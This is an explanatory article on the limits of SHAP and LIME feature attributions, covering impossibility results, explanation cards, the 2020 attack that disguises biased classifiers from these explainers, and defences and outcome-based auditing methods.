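In an additive model, an irrelevant feature always has a marginal score of zero because its term is constant. If the term could change, the output would change too, and the feature would be relevant. A relevant feature can also score zero if its term equals that term's average. The rule for irrelevant features applies only to the model's numerical output, not to decisions based on it. Suppose a lender approves applicants when 3x₁ + x₂ is at least 3, where both features are 0 or 1 and each value is equally common. Feature 1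 alone decides the approval, but feature 2 still has a marginal score of 0.5 when explaining the value of 3x₁ + x₂ for an applicant with two ones.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* points out the converse: if each feature's SHAP score depends only on that feature's value, the model must be additive, because its output is the sum of those scores and a constant. Checking whether people with the same value for a feature get the same score for it is therefore a useful test for interactions.

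### What one score leaves open

Additivity doesn't make a single score a guide to what happens nearby. Suppose two models predict a patient's risk from age alone, and all five ages in the table are equally common:

| Age | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both models output 2 at age 40 and have an average output of 1.2, so a 40-year-old's age gets a score of 0.8 in either model. Ten years later, the predicted risk would be higher in model A and lower in model B, but we can't tell from the score which model we have.

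In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind for methods whose scores satisfy efficiency and linearity, as SHAP's do. They assume that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

Under these assumptions, suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near an input, such as whether the output rises or falls with age. The worst-case chances of being right under each hypothesis add up to at most 1, which is no better than guessing at random. The result also affects attempts to find spurious features or to tell people how they could change a decision.

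This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads for most models, and someone who already knows that the model is simple can infer more from the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model to answer it. In the example above, running the model at ages 40 and 50 would show whether its output rises between them.

### Explanation cards

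The explanation-card paper turns this advice into a document that accompanies the scores. The company that provides the model has to state which conclusions a user can draw, so that the user doesn't need to know the theory. In its medical example, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP score of −0.22, while a 53-year-old's has a score of zero. The doctor might conclude that:

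- similar patients have similar scores for age;
- this patient's predicted risk would be higher if she were ten years older;
- predicted risk rises with age in general.

The first conclusion requires stable scores. If each feature's score changes by at most a small amount within a group of similar patients, the prediction can change by at most the sum of those amounts. A complex model's scores may not be this stable. In one of the paper's examples, patients of almost the same age have scores with opposite signs.

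The other two conclusions require the model to be at least roughly additive. The explanation-card paper shows a case where the scores for age rise steadily from younger to older patients, but increasing one patient's age lowers her predicted risk. This can happen because changing her age also changes the scores of her other features, which a chart of age scores doesn't show.

To build the card, the software takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, plots their SHAP scores against age, and fits a curve to the points. It then varies each neighbour's age while keeping their other features fixed, and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the curve as the approximate effect of age on predictions for similar patients. If they are far apart, the card shows a warning not to.

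Applying this check to all four kinds of bus passenger would show that taking away a pass lowers the fare by 1 euro off-peak and raises it by 3 euros at peak times. These effects differ so much that no single number could describe the effect of having a pass.

The paper also uses the scatter in the SHAP scores to bound the error of an additive approximation. For each feature, it measures how much the score varies among similar patients with the same value of that feature. If this variance is at most ε on average for each of d features, some additive model matches the original within the group with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features and a typical scatter of 0.01 in each score, ε is 0.0001, and the typical error of the approximation is at most 0.1. An error of that size could matter if the output is a probability, but the bound covers the worst case, in which the ten errors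 reinforce one another, so the actual error may be much smaller.

The check covers only the model's predictions, not heart disease itself, and its result depends on the group of neighbours. A smaller group makes a simple pattern more likely, but the conclusions then apply to fewer patients. If the model has strong interactions, the doctor may learn from the card only that she can't interpret the score for age by itself.

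## The 2020 attack on LIME and SHAP

An explanation card helps only if the company that writes it wants its users to understand the model. A lender whose model discriminates has a reason to hide the discrimination. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) tested whether LIME and SHAP would expose such a model. They built and disguised classifiers that decided solely by race or gender. In most of the test cases, neither method ranked race or gender as the most important feature.

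### Why a disguise is possible

LIME and SHAP both test a model by running it on synthetic rows. Many of these are off-distribution, like the person who weighs 120 kilograms and has a body mass index of 19. An explanation therefore depends partly on the model's outputs for people who don't exist, and a model can use different rules for them than for real people.

Synthetic rows can differ greatly from real ones. Slack and colleagues plotted criminal defendants' records in two dimensions alongside the altered copies that LIME makes of them, and the copies were distributed very differently from the originals.

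*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness more generally. The models in a Rashomon set make similar predictions on the same data, but their explanations can differ because the models differ on inputs that no real applicant would have, as with the two census networks that Frye and colleagues compared.

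Slack and colleagues used Kernel SHAP with its usual marginal filling, so sampling more coalitions would not have helped.

### The test and its results

Slack and colleagues used three datasets:

- **COMPAS** contains records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, about half of them African-American. The task is to predict who is at high risk of reoffending.
- **Communities and Crime** describes 1,994 communities in the United States. The task is to predict whether a community's rate of violent crime is above the median. Here the sensitive feature is the white share of the population, which ranges from under 3% to over 99%.
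- **German Credit** covers 1,000 loan applicants, 69% of them men. The task is to tell good customers from bad ones.

The original classifiers used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. We therefore know the true reason for each decision, which is rarely possible with a trained model, and can check the explanations against that reason.

The researchers set aside a tenth of each dataset for testing (about 620 defendants, 200 communities and 100 applicants) and counted how often the disguise removed the sensitive feature from first place. One innocuous feature was meant to replace it in the basic test, and two in a harder variant that they ran on two of the datasets.

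| Dataset | LIME, basic test | SHAP, basic test | SHAP, harder variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | – |

LIME failed almost completely. When explaining the original classifier's decision about one defendant, it gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and every other feature zero. For the disguised classifier, it gave race a coefficient of zero and an artificial feature unrelated to race 0.42. LIME did not usually rank the sensitive feature second or third either. The sensitive feature appeared in those places about as often as features that played no part in the decision.

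In German Credit, the innocuous feature was a real one, the loan rate as a percentage of income. An applicant who saw it at the top of her explanation would have no reason to be suspicious.

SHAP did somewhat better than LIME, and still ranked race first for 16% of the COMPAS defendants. This contradicts the paper's introduction, where "Fooling LIME and SHAP" states that the explanations did not flag race or gender as important for any test case. An auditor who explained 20 of the defendants at random would have about a 97% chance of seeing race ranked first, but a defendant who saw only her own explanation probably would not see it. In the basic test on Communities and Crime, looking at more explanations would not have helped, because the disguise worked every time.

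Changing the settings of LIME and SHAP did little to prevent the attack. LIME was just as easy to mislead with a different similarity measure or neighbourhood size. Summarising SHAP's background data more or less finely did not help either, and using a row of zeros as the background made SHAP's results worse. But a disguise designed for LIME did not work against SHAP, and one designed for SHAP had mixed success against LIME, so a sharp disagreement between the two methods about a model is worth investigating.

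Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack in *Rule of Thumb*, using credit and criminal-justice data, and found that it still worked. In nine of ten experiments, LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in at most 5% of cases. In the tenth, they ranked it first more often, but a decoy still came first more often. The researchers were promoting a rival explanation method, so they had an interest in showing LIME and SHAP at their worst, but their findings agree with the original ones.

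### Why SHAP was harder to mislead

Slack and colleagues attribute SHAP's better results in the harder variant to efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. If no single feature accounts for that difference, SHAP has to spread it over several.

Suppose a defendant's prediction is 0.5 above the average, and the disguise is imperfect, so race keeps a score of 0.2. The other features' scores must then add up to 0.3. If one innocuous feature gets all of that, it ranks first and race ranks second. If two innocuous features share it equally, each gets 0.15 and race ranks first.

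LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to any particular total. In the harder variant, the two innocuous features took the top two places in nearly all of LIME's explanations.

The example also shows a limitation of the test, which records whether race ranks first but not how large its score is. Race scores 0.2 whether it comes first or second, so its bar in a SHAP chart would be the same length. The drop from 84% to 67% on COMPAS shows that race came first more often, but its scores may not have been any larger. Readers who look at the size of every bar are harder to mislead than those who look only at the top feature.

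### What the disguise cost

A deceiver wants the disguised model to make the same decisions as the original. It did so for every held-out case in the LIME tests, but in the SHAP tests it agreed with the original on only 91% of cases in COMPAS, 75% in Communities and Crime, and 80% in German Credit.

An agreement of 75% is lower than it sounds, because two unrelated yes-or-no rules that each give "yes" half the time agree on 50% of cases. If the disguised model followed an unrelated rule of this kind whenever it did not follow race, it would have to do so for about half of the communities to disagree with the original on a quarter of them. For that half, an explanation that named the innocuous feature would be true. Some of the innocuous explanations may therefore have been accurate, so SHAP's failure on this dataset is less clear than the figure of 100% suggests. On COMPAS the same calculation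 gives about 18% of defendants, so most of the innocuous explanations there were probably false.

The disguised models still discriminated severely. The original COMPAS classifier gave all African-American defendants one label and everyone else the other. If the disguised version differed from it equally often in both groups, it labelled about 91% of African-American defendants high-risk and about 9% of the others. An auditor who compared these rates would notice the discrimination at once, so the disguise would work only on one who looked at the explanations and not at the decisions.

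### What an innocuous explanation can establish

Slack and colleagues conclude that existing explanation methods are not enough to determine whether a classifier discriminates, and their results support this. If a chart gives race a small score, a reader who knows nothing else about the model cannot tell whether it makes little use of race or was built to hide discrimination. A chart with race at the top is more useful, since a company trying to hide discrimination would not choose to produce it. It is a good reason to investigate, but not proof, because marginal scores can also mislead by accident.

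The study shows that a biased classifier can be disguised this way, which matters most where someone relies on an explanation as evidence of fairness. It doesn't show how often anyone does this. The researchers built their own classifiers, and the paper reports no case of a company deploying one. Their biased classifiers also based decisions on a sensitive attribute alone, such as gender. A lender is more likely to use a model that combines gender with income, debts and payment history, and the experiment didn't test whether such a partial bias would be easier or harder to hide.

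Rawal and colleagues report in *Rule of Thumb* that the European Medicines Agency says explainability metrics such as SHAP and LIME should be used in reviewing and monitoring black-box models. Using these metrics seems reasonable as one check among several, but it would be much weaker as the only check on a company with something to hide.

### Changing the data instead of the model

Attacks on explanations have since become their own research field. The 2023 survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* lists manipulated models, poisoned data, altered inputs and hidden backdoors as the most common types of attack.

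Several later studies changed SHAP scores without changing the model. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge et al., 2022) found that a selectively chosen background sample typically cut the sensitive feature's score by about 90% on two datasets and 50% on two others, and that the auditor's statistical tests consistently failed to detect this. *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2022) showed on healthcare and finance tasks that altering the data can change SHAP's explanations. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang et al., 2025) found that grouping ages into bands could move age by as many as 20 places in SHAP's ranking, and that merging racial categories could reduce race's importance to nearly zero.

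So an auditor who has confirmed that the model is genuine still needs to ask where the background data came from and how the company encoded the features. An analyst who groups ages into bands for ordinary reasons may also make age look unimportant without meaning to.

### Explanations from an interested party

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that a company can get an explanation that suits it without an attack. The paper distinguishes between cooperative contexts, where the people who give and receive an explanation want the same thing, and adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. For example, a company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it all want the tool to work well. But when a bank rejects a loan application, the applicant may use the bank's explanation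 to contest the decision, so the bank has a reason to prefer an explanation that she can't easily challenge.

The bank can choose among many explanations without falsifying any of them. Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that affect the explanation: the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data (for SHAP, the background data).

The choice of model can change the SHAP explanation even when accuracy hardly differs. In one experiment, a linear regression and a random forest predicted the progression of diabetes with accuracies of 71% and 74%, and they agreed on 94% of their predictions. Yet their SHAP scores differed for a patient to whom both gave the same prediction. A company with two such models could deploy the one with the more convenient explanations and truthfully say that it was about as accurate as the other.

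The reference data can matter even more. Suppose a lender explains its rejection of a woman by comparing her only with other women. Marginal SHAP fills in her gender from this background data, so the value never changes and gender gets a score of exactly zero, even if the model rejects every woman. The lender could defend the choice by saying that it compared similar applicants. In a related example from Bordt and colleagues, changing the background data from one of two population groups to everyone moves nearly all the credit from one feature to another.

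They argue that no examiner can settle such disputes by finding the correct explanation, because a complicated model doesn't have a unique one. Sundararajan and Najmi raised the same difficulty about the choice of v(S). In a cooperative context, people can try several versions and learn from each, but in an adversarial one the company chooses the version and the applicant sees only the result.

Bordt and colleagues also question the idea that explanations build trust. We trust an expert's explanations partly because we can check them over time and would stop trusting her if they kept turning out to be wrong. A rejected loan applicant usually gets one explanation of one decision and may never deal with the bank again, so the bank loses little if the explanation is misleading.

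They advise an outside examiner to ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions. To check whether an explanation reflects the model at all, the examiner must be able to run the model. But if she can run it, she can measure directly how it treats different groups, using data she chose herself. With the source code, she could check that the company had implemented SHAP properly, but not that it had chosen the right model or background data.

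This advice would have exposed the classifiers in the 2020 experiment, since their decisions differed so much by race or gender. But explanations can still be useful when an examiner can run the model. In the audit that Laberge and colleagues describe, the auditor has already found unequal outcomes, and the company replies that its model doesn't use gender, only features associated with it. In their example, a job requires lifting heavy objects, so a model that considers only height and muscle mass would hire more men. Comparing hiring rates can't show whether the company is telling the truth, so the auditor turns to SHAP.

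An examiner could also change only the recorded gender of each applicant and see whether the decision changes. The result is easier to interpret than a SHAP score. The altered record is still synthetic, but it is usually much closer to a real person than SHAP's mixtures are. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as she designs them herself. The 2020 experiment suggests that this isn't always enough, since Slack and colleagues assumed that customers and regulators would run LIME or SHAP themselves, and the disguise still worked. Independence protects an examiner from a company's selective choices, but she can still be misled if her tool depends on unrealistic inputs.

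Bordt and colleagues made their legal argument when the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, and the EU adopted the final version in 2024. They found no general duty to explain decisions in either the draft or the EU's data protection regulation. They added that if the final Act did impose a strong duty for high-risk uses, companies would have to replace black-box models there with models simple enough to interpret directly. They expected such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

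Bordt and colleagues do not object to explanations in cooperative contexts. For example, a developer who runs SHAP on her own model to find bugs has nothing to gain from a chart that makes the model look better than it is.

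## Defences against manipulated explanations

The disguised models in the 2020 attack contain a detector, a classifier trained to distinguish real rows from the synthetic ones that LIME and SHAP create. The model applies its biased rule to rows that the detector classifies as real and a harmless rule to the rest. A defence can make the synthetic rows harder to recognise, look for models that treat them differently from real rows, or combine explanation methods so that one disguise doesn't work against all of them.

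Researchers have tested the defences of LIME and SHAP described here only against this attack and close variants, so it is unclear how well they would work against a manipulated background sample or a convenient encoding of the features.

### Focused sampling

*Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares the attack to the scandal over cars that recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. The proposed defence uses a data generator, a model that learns the distribution of the training data and produces similar rows. When SHAP hides the price of a large house, a generator that has learned how price depends on size will mostly fill in high prices, which are harder for a detector to spot as artificial.

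Their most successful generator builds a forest of random trees from the training data. To create a row, it follows a path down a tree and sets feature values at the splits. When it reaches a leaf, it draws the remaining values from the training rows there.

They repeated the attack on the three datasets from 2020 and made the test harder by letting the attacker train the detector with the same generators. With the tree-based generator, LIME became much more robust on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. That dataset has 100 features, including population shares that must add up to 1. A generator is unlikely to reproduce such a strict rule, so a detector can learn to spot generated data by checking it. With a variational autoencoder as the generator, LIME was easier to mislead than before.

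SHAP benefited less from the generators than LIME did. LIME can use the generated rows whole, but SHAP still replaces some of their values with values from the row being explained, and the mixture can be unrealistic even if both rows are plausible. Without an attack, the generators barely changed SHAP's scores but changed LIME's considerably. IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values purely by sampling, was already quite robust without a generator, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend it for sensitive uses.

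### Knockoffs

Blesch, Wright and Watson (2023), in *Unfooling SHAP and SAGE*, fill in unknown features with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features with a special property. Swapping any set of features for their copies leaves the joint distribution unchanged:

$$(X_S,\tilde X_{\bar S})\;\overset{d}{=}\;(X_S,X_{\bar S})$$

The tilde marks the knockoffs, and the sign in the middle means "has the same distribution as". Rows that mix real values with knockoffs are therefore distributed like real rows, so a detector can't learn to tell them apart. The software can also generate the knockoffs once and use them for every coalition, whereas conditional scores require a separate distribution for each coalition.

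Blesch and colleagues repeated the German Credit attack on 99 test applicants, with ten knockoffs for each. Ordinary SHAP usually ranked the innocuous loan rate first, while SHAP with knockoffs exposed the model's use of gender for most applicants. The detector in this test had learned to recognise ordinary SHAP rows, so Blesch and colleagues also trained detectors on knockoff rows. These detectors hid the use of gender only if they also mistook many real applicants for synthetic rows, and the model then applied the innocuous rule to those applicants too.

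Knockoffs also protected SAGE, a method that uses Shapley values to divide a model's overall predictive performance among its features. In simulations with four equally correlated features, the attack hid the sensitive feature from ordinary SAGE at correlations of 0.5 and above. With knockoffs, SAGE ranked that feature first at every correlation from 0 to 0.9.

The guarantee holds only for valid knockoffs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) cautions that knockoffs do not match the original distribution in most realistic cases.

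### Neighbourhood SHAP

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, keep the real background rows but give more weight to those that resemble the row to explain:

$$v(S)\approx\frac{\sum_k w_k\,f(x_S^*,x_{\bar S}^{(k)})}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x_{\bar S}^*,x_{\bar S}^{(k)})^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here D is the distance between the two rows on the unknown features, and σ is the bandwidth. A very large bandwidth gives every row the same weight, as in Kernel SHAP. A small bandwidth puts nearly all the weight on similar rows, and mixing two similar rows usually gives a realistic result. Users can try several bandwidths without running the model again, because only the weights change.

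Detectors were much worse at recognising the synthetic rows when the bandwidth was small. In a version of the COMPAS attack, the decoy feature had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, and race had a larger share of the total than in Kernel SHAP. This result is encouraging but covers only ten randomly chosen defendants.

### What the defended scores compare

All these defences change the value function, so they also change what the scores measure. We can see the size of this change in the earlier model that returns the first of two features. The features have a correlation of 0.9, and we explain the row (1, 1). We build the knockoffs with the standard construction for normally distributed features.

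| Method | Feature the model uses | Feature it ignores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Neighbourhood SHAP, σ = 1 | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.21 |
| SHAP with knockoffs | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

Marginal and conditional SHAP divide the difference between this row's output and the overall average among the features. Neighbourhood SHAP compares the row with similar rows, whose average output is 0.79. The knockoffs' average output is even closer to the row's, at 0.89, which leaves only 0.11 to divide.

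Blesch and colleagues acknowledge this effect. They expect smaller scores because the software makes the knockoffs from all the values in a row, including those that SHAP is supposed to treat as unknown. In the extreme case, the other features determine a feature exactly, as with the last of several shares that add up to 1. Its only valid knockoff is then the original value, so its score is zero even if the model uses only that feature.

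Neighbourhood SHAP can also shrink the score an auditor is looking for. Suppose a model approves all men and rejects all women, half of the applicants are men, and gender is independent of the other features. A rejected woman's gender has a marginal score of −0.5. With gender coded as 0 or 1 and a bandwidth of 0.5, her Neighbourhood SHAP score for gender is about −0.02, because the comparison gives men very little weight. Gender still ranks first, since the other features score zero, but its small score understates how much it affected the decision.

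A score can change sign between methods even without an attack. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a prediction of bicycle rentals on a very warm day. Marginal SHAP gave temperature a positive score because warm days have more rentals than average. Neighbourhood SHAP with a small bandwidth gave it a negative score because rentals fall slightly as temperature rises among similarly warm days. Both scores are reasonable, but an auditor who switches methods for safety should tell the reader which comparison the new scores are based on.

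### Detecting a model that treats synthetic rows differently

Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for the disguise itself. The auditor first collects real records and the model's decisions on them. For each new row, the software finds the 15 nearest real records and compares their decisions with the model's decision on that row:

$$\text{score}=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

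Here d_same is the distance to neighbours with the same decision, and d_other is the distance to neighbours with a different one. If d_same is 1 and d_other is 3, the score is 0.75. If no neighbour has the same decision, the software treats d_same as infinite, so the score is 0, which marks the decision as abnormal.

A disguised model often applies a different rule to synthetic rows than to the real records around them, so those rows get many low scores. The test measures how much lower the scores of the synthetic rows are than those of real ones. Carmichael and Scheirer tried it with three undisguised and five disguised classifiers:

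| Explanation method | Gap without a disguise | Gap with a disguise |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0 and 0.12 identifies every disguise without a false alarm. For LIME, the threshold has to be between 0.11 and 0.12, and an auditor with a new dataset would not know in advance where to set it. The undisguised classifiers also all followed a simple rule, whereas an undisguised model trained on real data may behave erratically on off-distribution points, and the test could wrongly flag it as disguised.

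The same scores can be used to repair an explanation. The software discards synthetic rows with abnormal decisions and draws new ones until it has enough. In nearly all the tests, this restored the sensitive feature to first place in most explanations. The exception was LIME on Communities and Crime with one decoy, where the feature only became more common in second place. The test for a disguise still identified that model as disguised, so an auditor would have known not to trust the explanation.

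The method needs few real records, since its accuracy on COMPAS hardly fell when it used only 10% of the data. But those records may be hard to obtain, and a company might notice thousands of unusual queries. Carmichael and Scheirer also did not test a model that disguises its behaviour only occasionally, which would be harder to detect.

In a 2026 replication of the attack, Rawal and colleagues tested whether measures of explanation quality could distinguish correct explanations from manipulated ones. One measure, AXE, always gave the correct explanations a better average score. This could help an auditor choose between conflicting explanations, but the best-scoring one will still be misleading if all of them are.

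### Combining LIME and SHAP

An attack that works against one explanation method may fail against another. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* describes an early defence for image classifiers that averages the explanations from several methods, so that an attack on one has less influence on the result.

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) combined LIME and SHAP in *SHLIME* by multiplying each feature's two scores. They tested this on COMPAS with detectors of varying quality, measured by F1, a score that reaches 1 for a perfect detector. SHAP became gradually easier to mislead as F1 rose above about 0.5, while LIME held up until about 0.75 and then failed abruptly. The accuracy of SHLIME's explanations stayed above 0.8 until an F1 of about 0.75 and then declined more gradually than LIME's.

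The attacker in these tests had trained the detectors against LIME or SHAP, but not against SHLIME. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison. They also did not test whether SHLIME explains ordinary models well.

Multiplication seems a poor way to combine LIME and SHAP scores. If a disguise reduces race's LIME score to zero, the product is zero whatever its SHAP score. Chauhan and colleagues chose multiplication partly because they believed SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can be negative, and two negative scores have a positive product. An auditor would learn more by seeing both explanations side by side.

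### What an auditor needs besides an explanation

Even a perfect defence would only give the auditor an accurate attribution. Suppose a lender's model approves everyone from certain neighbourhoods and rejects everyone else. Two ethnic groups have 500 applicants each, and 80% of group A but 40% of group B live in those neighbourhoods. The model receives ethnicity as an input but ignores it.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate | Marginal score for ethnicity |
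|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 400 | 80% | 0 |
| B | 500 | 200 | 40% | 0 |

The overall approval rate is 60%, so neighbourhood gets a score of 0.4 for an approved applicant and −0.6 for a rejected one. Ethnicity gets zero for all 1,000 people. These marginal scores are exact and the lender has disguised nothing, but the chart doesn't show that one group's approval rate is twice the other's. Conditional scores would show some difference, giving ethnicity 0.1 in group A and −0.1 in group B, but few readers would infer a gap of 40 percentage points from them.

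The auditor only has to count decisions to find the gap. With 500 applicants per group, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points either way. With 25 per group, it would be about 25 points, so a small audit could badly misjudge the gap.

The count doesn't show why the rates differ. If the auditor compares people within the same neighbourhood, the gap disappears, because the lender approves everyone in some neighbourhoods and no one in the others. This identifies the neighbourhood rule as the cause. Whether the lender may use that rule is a legal question.

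Measuring outcomes directly also defeats the 2020 disguise if the auditor uses real applications, because a model that passes by treating those applications fairly is no longer discriminating against the applicants. But a lender that can recognise the auditor's queries in some other way could still answer them differently, so it is safer to examine decisions the lender has already made about real customers.

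The auditor must also choose which records to examine. If the lender chose them in the example, it could hand over 150 approved and 100 rejected applicants from each group. Every record would be genuine, and the sample would show a 60% approval rate for both groups. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* describes a method that selects such samples while trying to avoid detection.

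SHAP's background data need the same care. Laberge and colleagues' biased-sampling attack manipulates only one sensitive feature and works only on marginal scores. They left an attack on conditional scores to future work, so switching to those scores is not a proven defence. It is simpler for the auditor to draw the background sample herself. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. Their generators also need this data.

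Two studies from 2026 tested direct measurement against dishonest participants. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* estimates the gap between groups by querying the model and filters out suspicious answers. On COMPAS, an adversary who tampered with answers at a high rate raised the average error only from 0.019 to 0.021. An error that size would hardly matter for a gap of 0.40. In the same test, the error of a method that tries to reconstruct the whole model rose from 0 to 0.074.

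Direct measurements of a model's bias also need safeguards against manipulation. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), 39 auditors pooled their measurements of a language model's bias, and up to 19 of them were dishonest. Without a defence, the dishonest auditors made the model look fair in 97% of audits. Taking the median of the measurements reduced this to 24%, and the study's own method to 3%.

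*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that a company can use explanations to mislead an auditor, even if its predictions are public, unless she inspects the model directly. In the lending example, she could still calculate the two approval rates from the public predictions if she knew each applicant's group.
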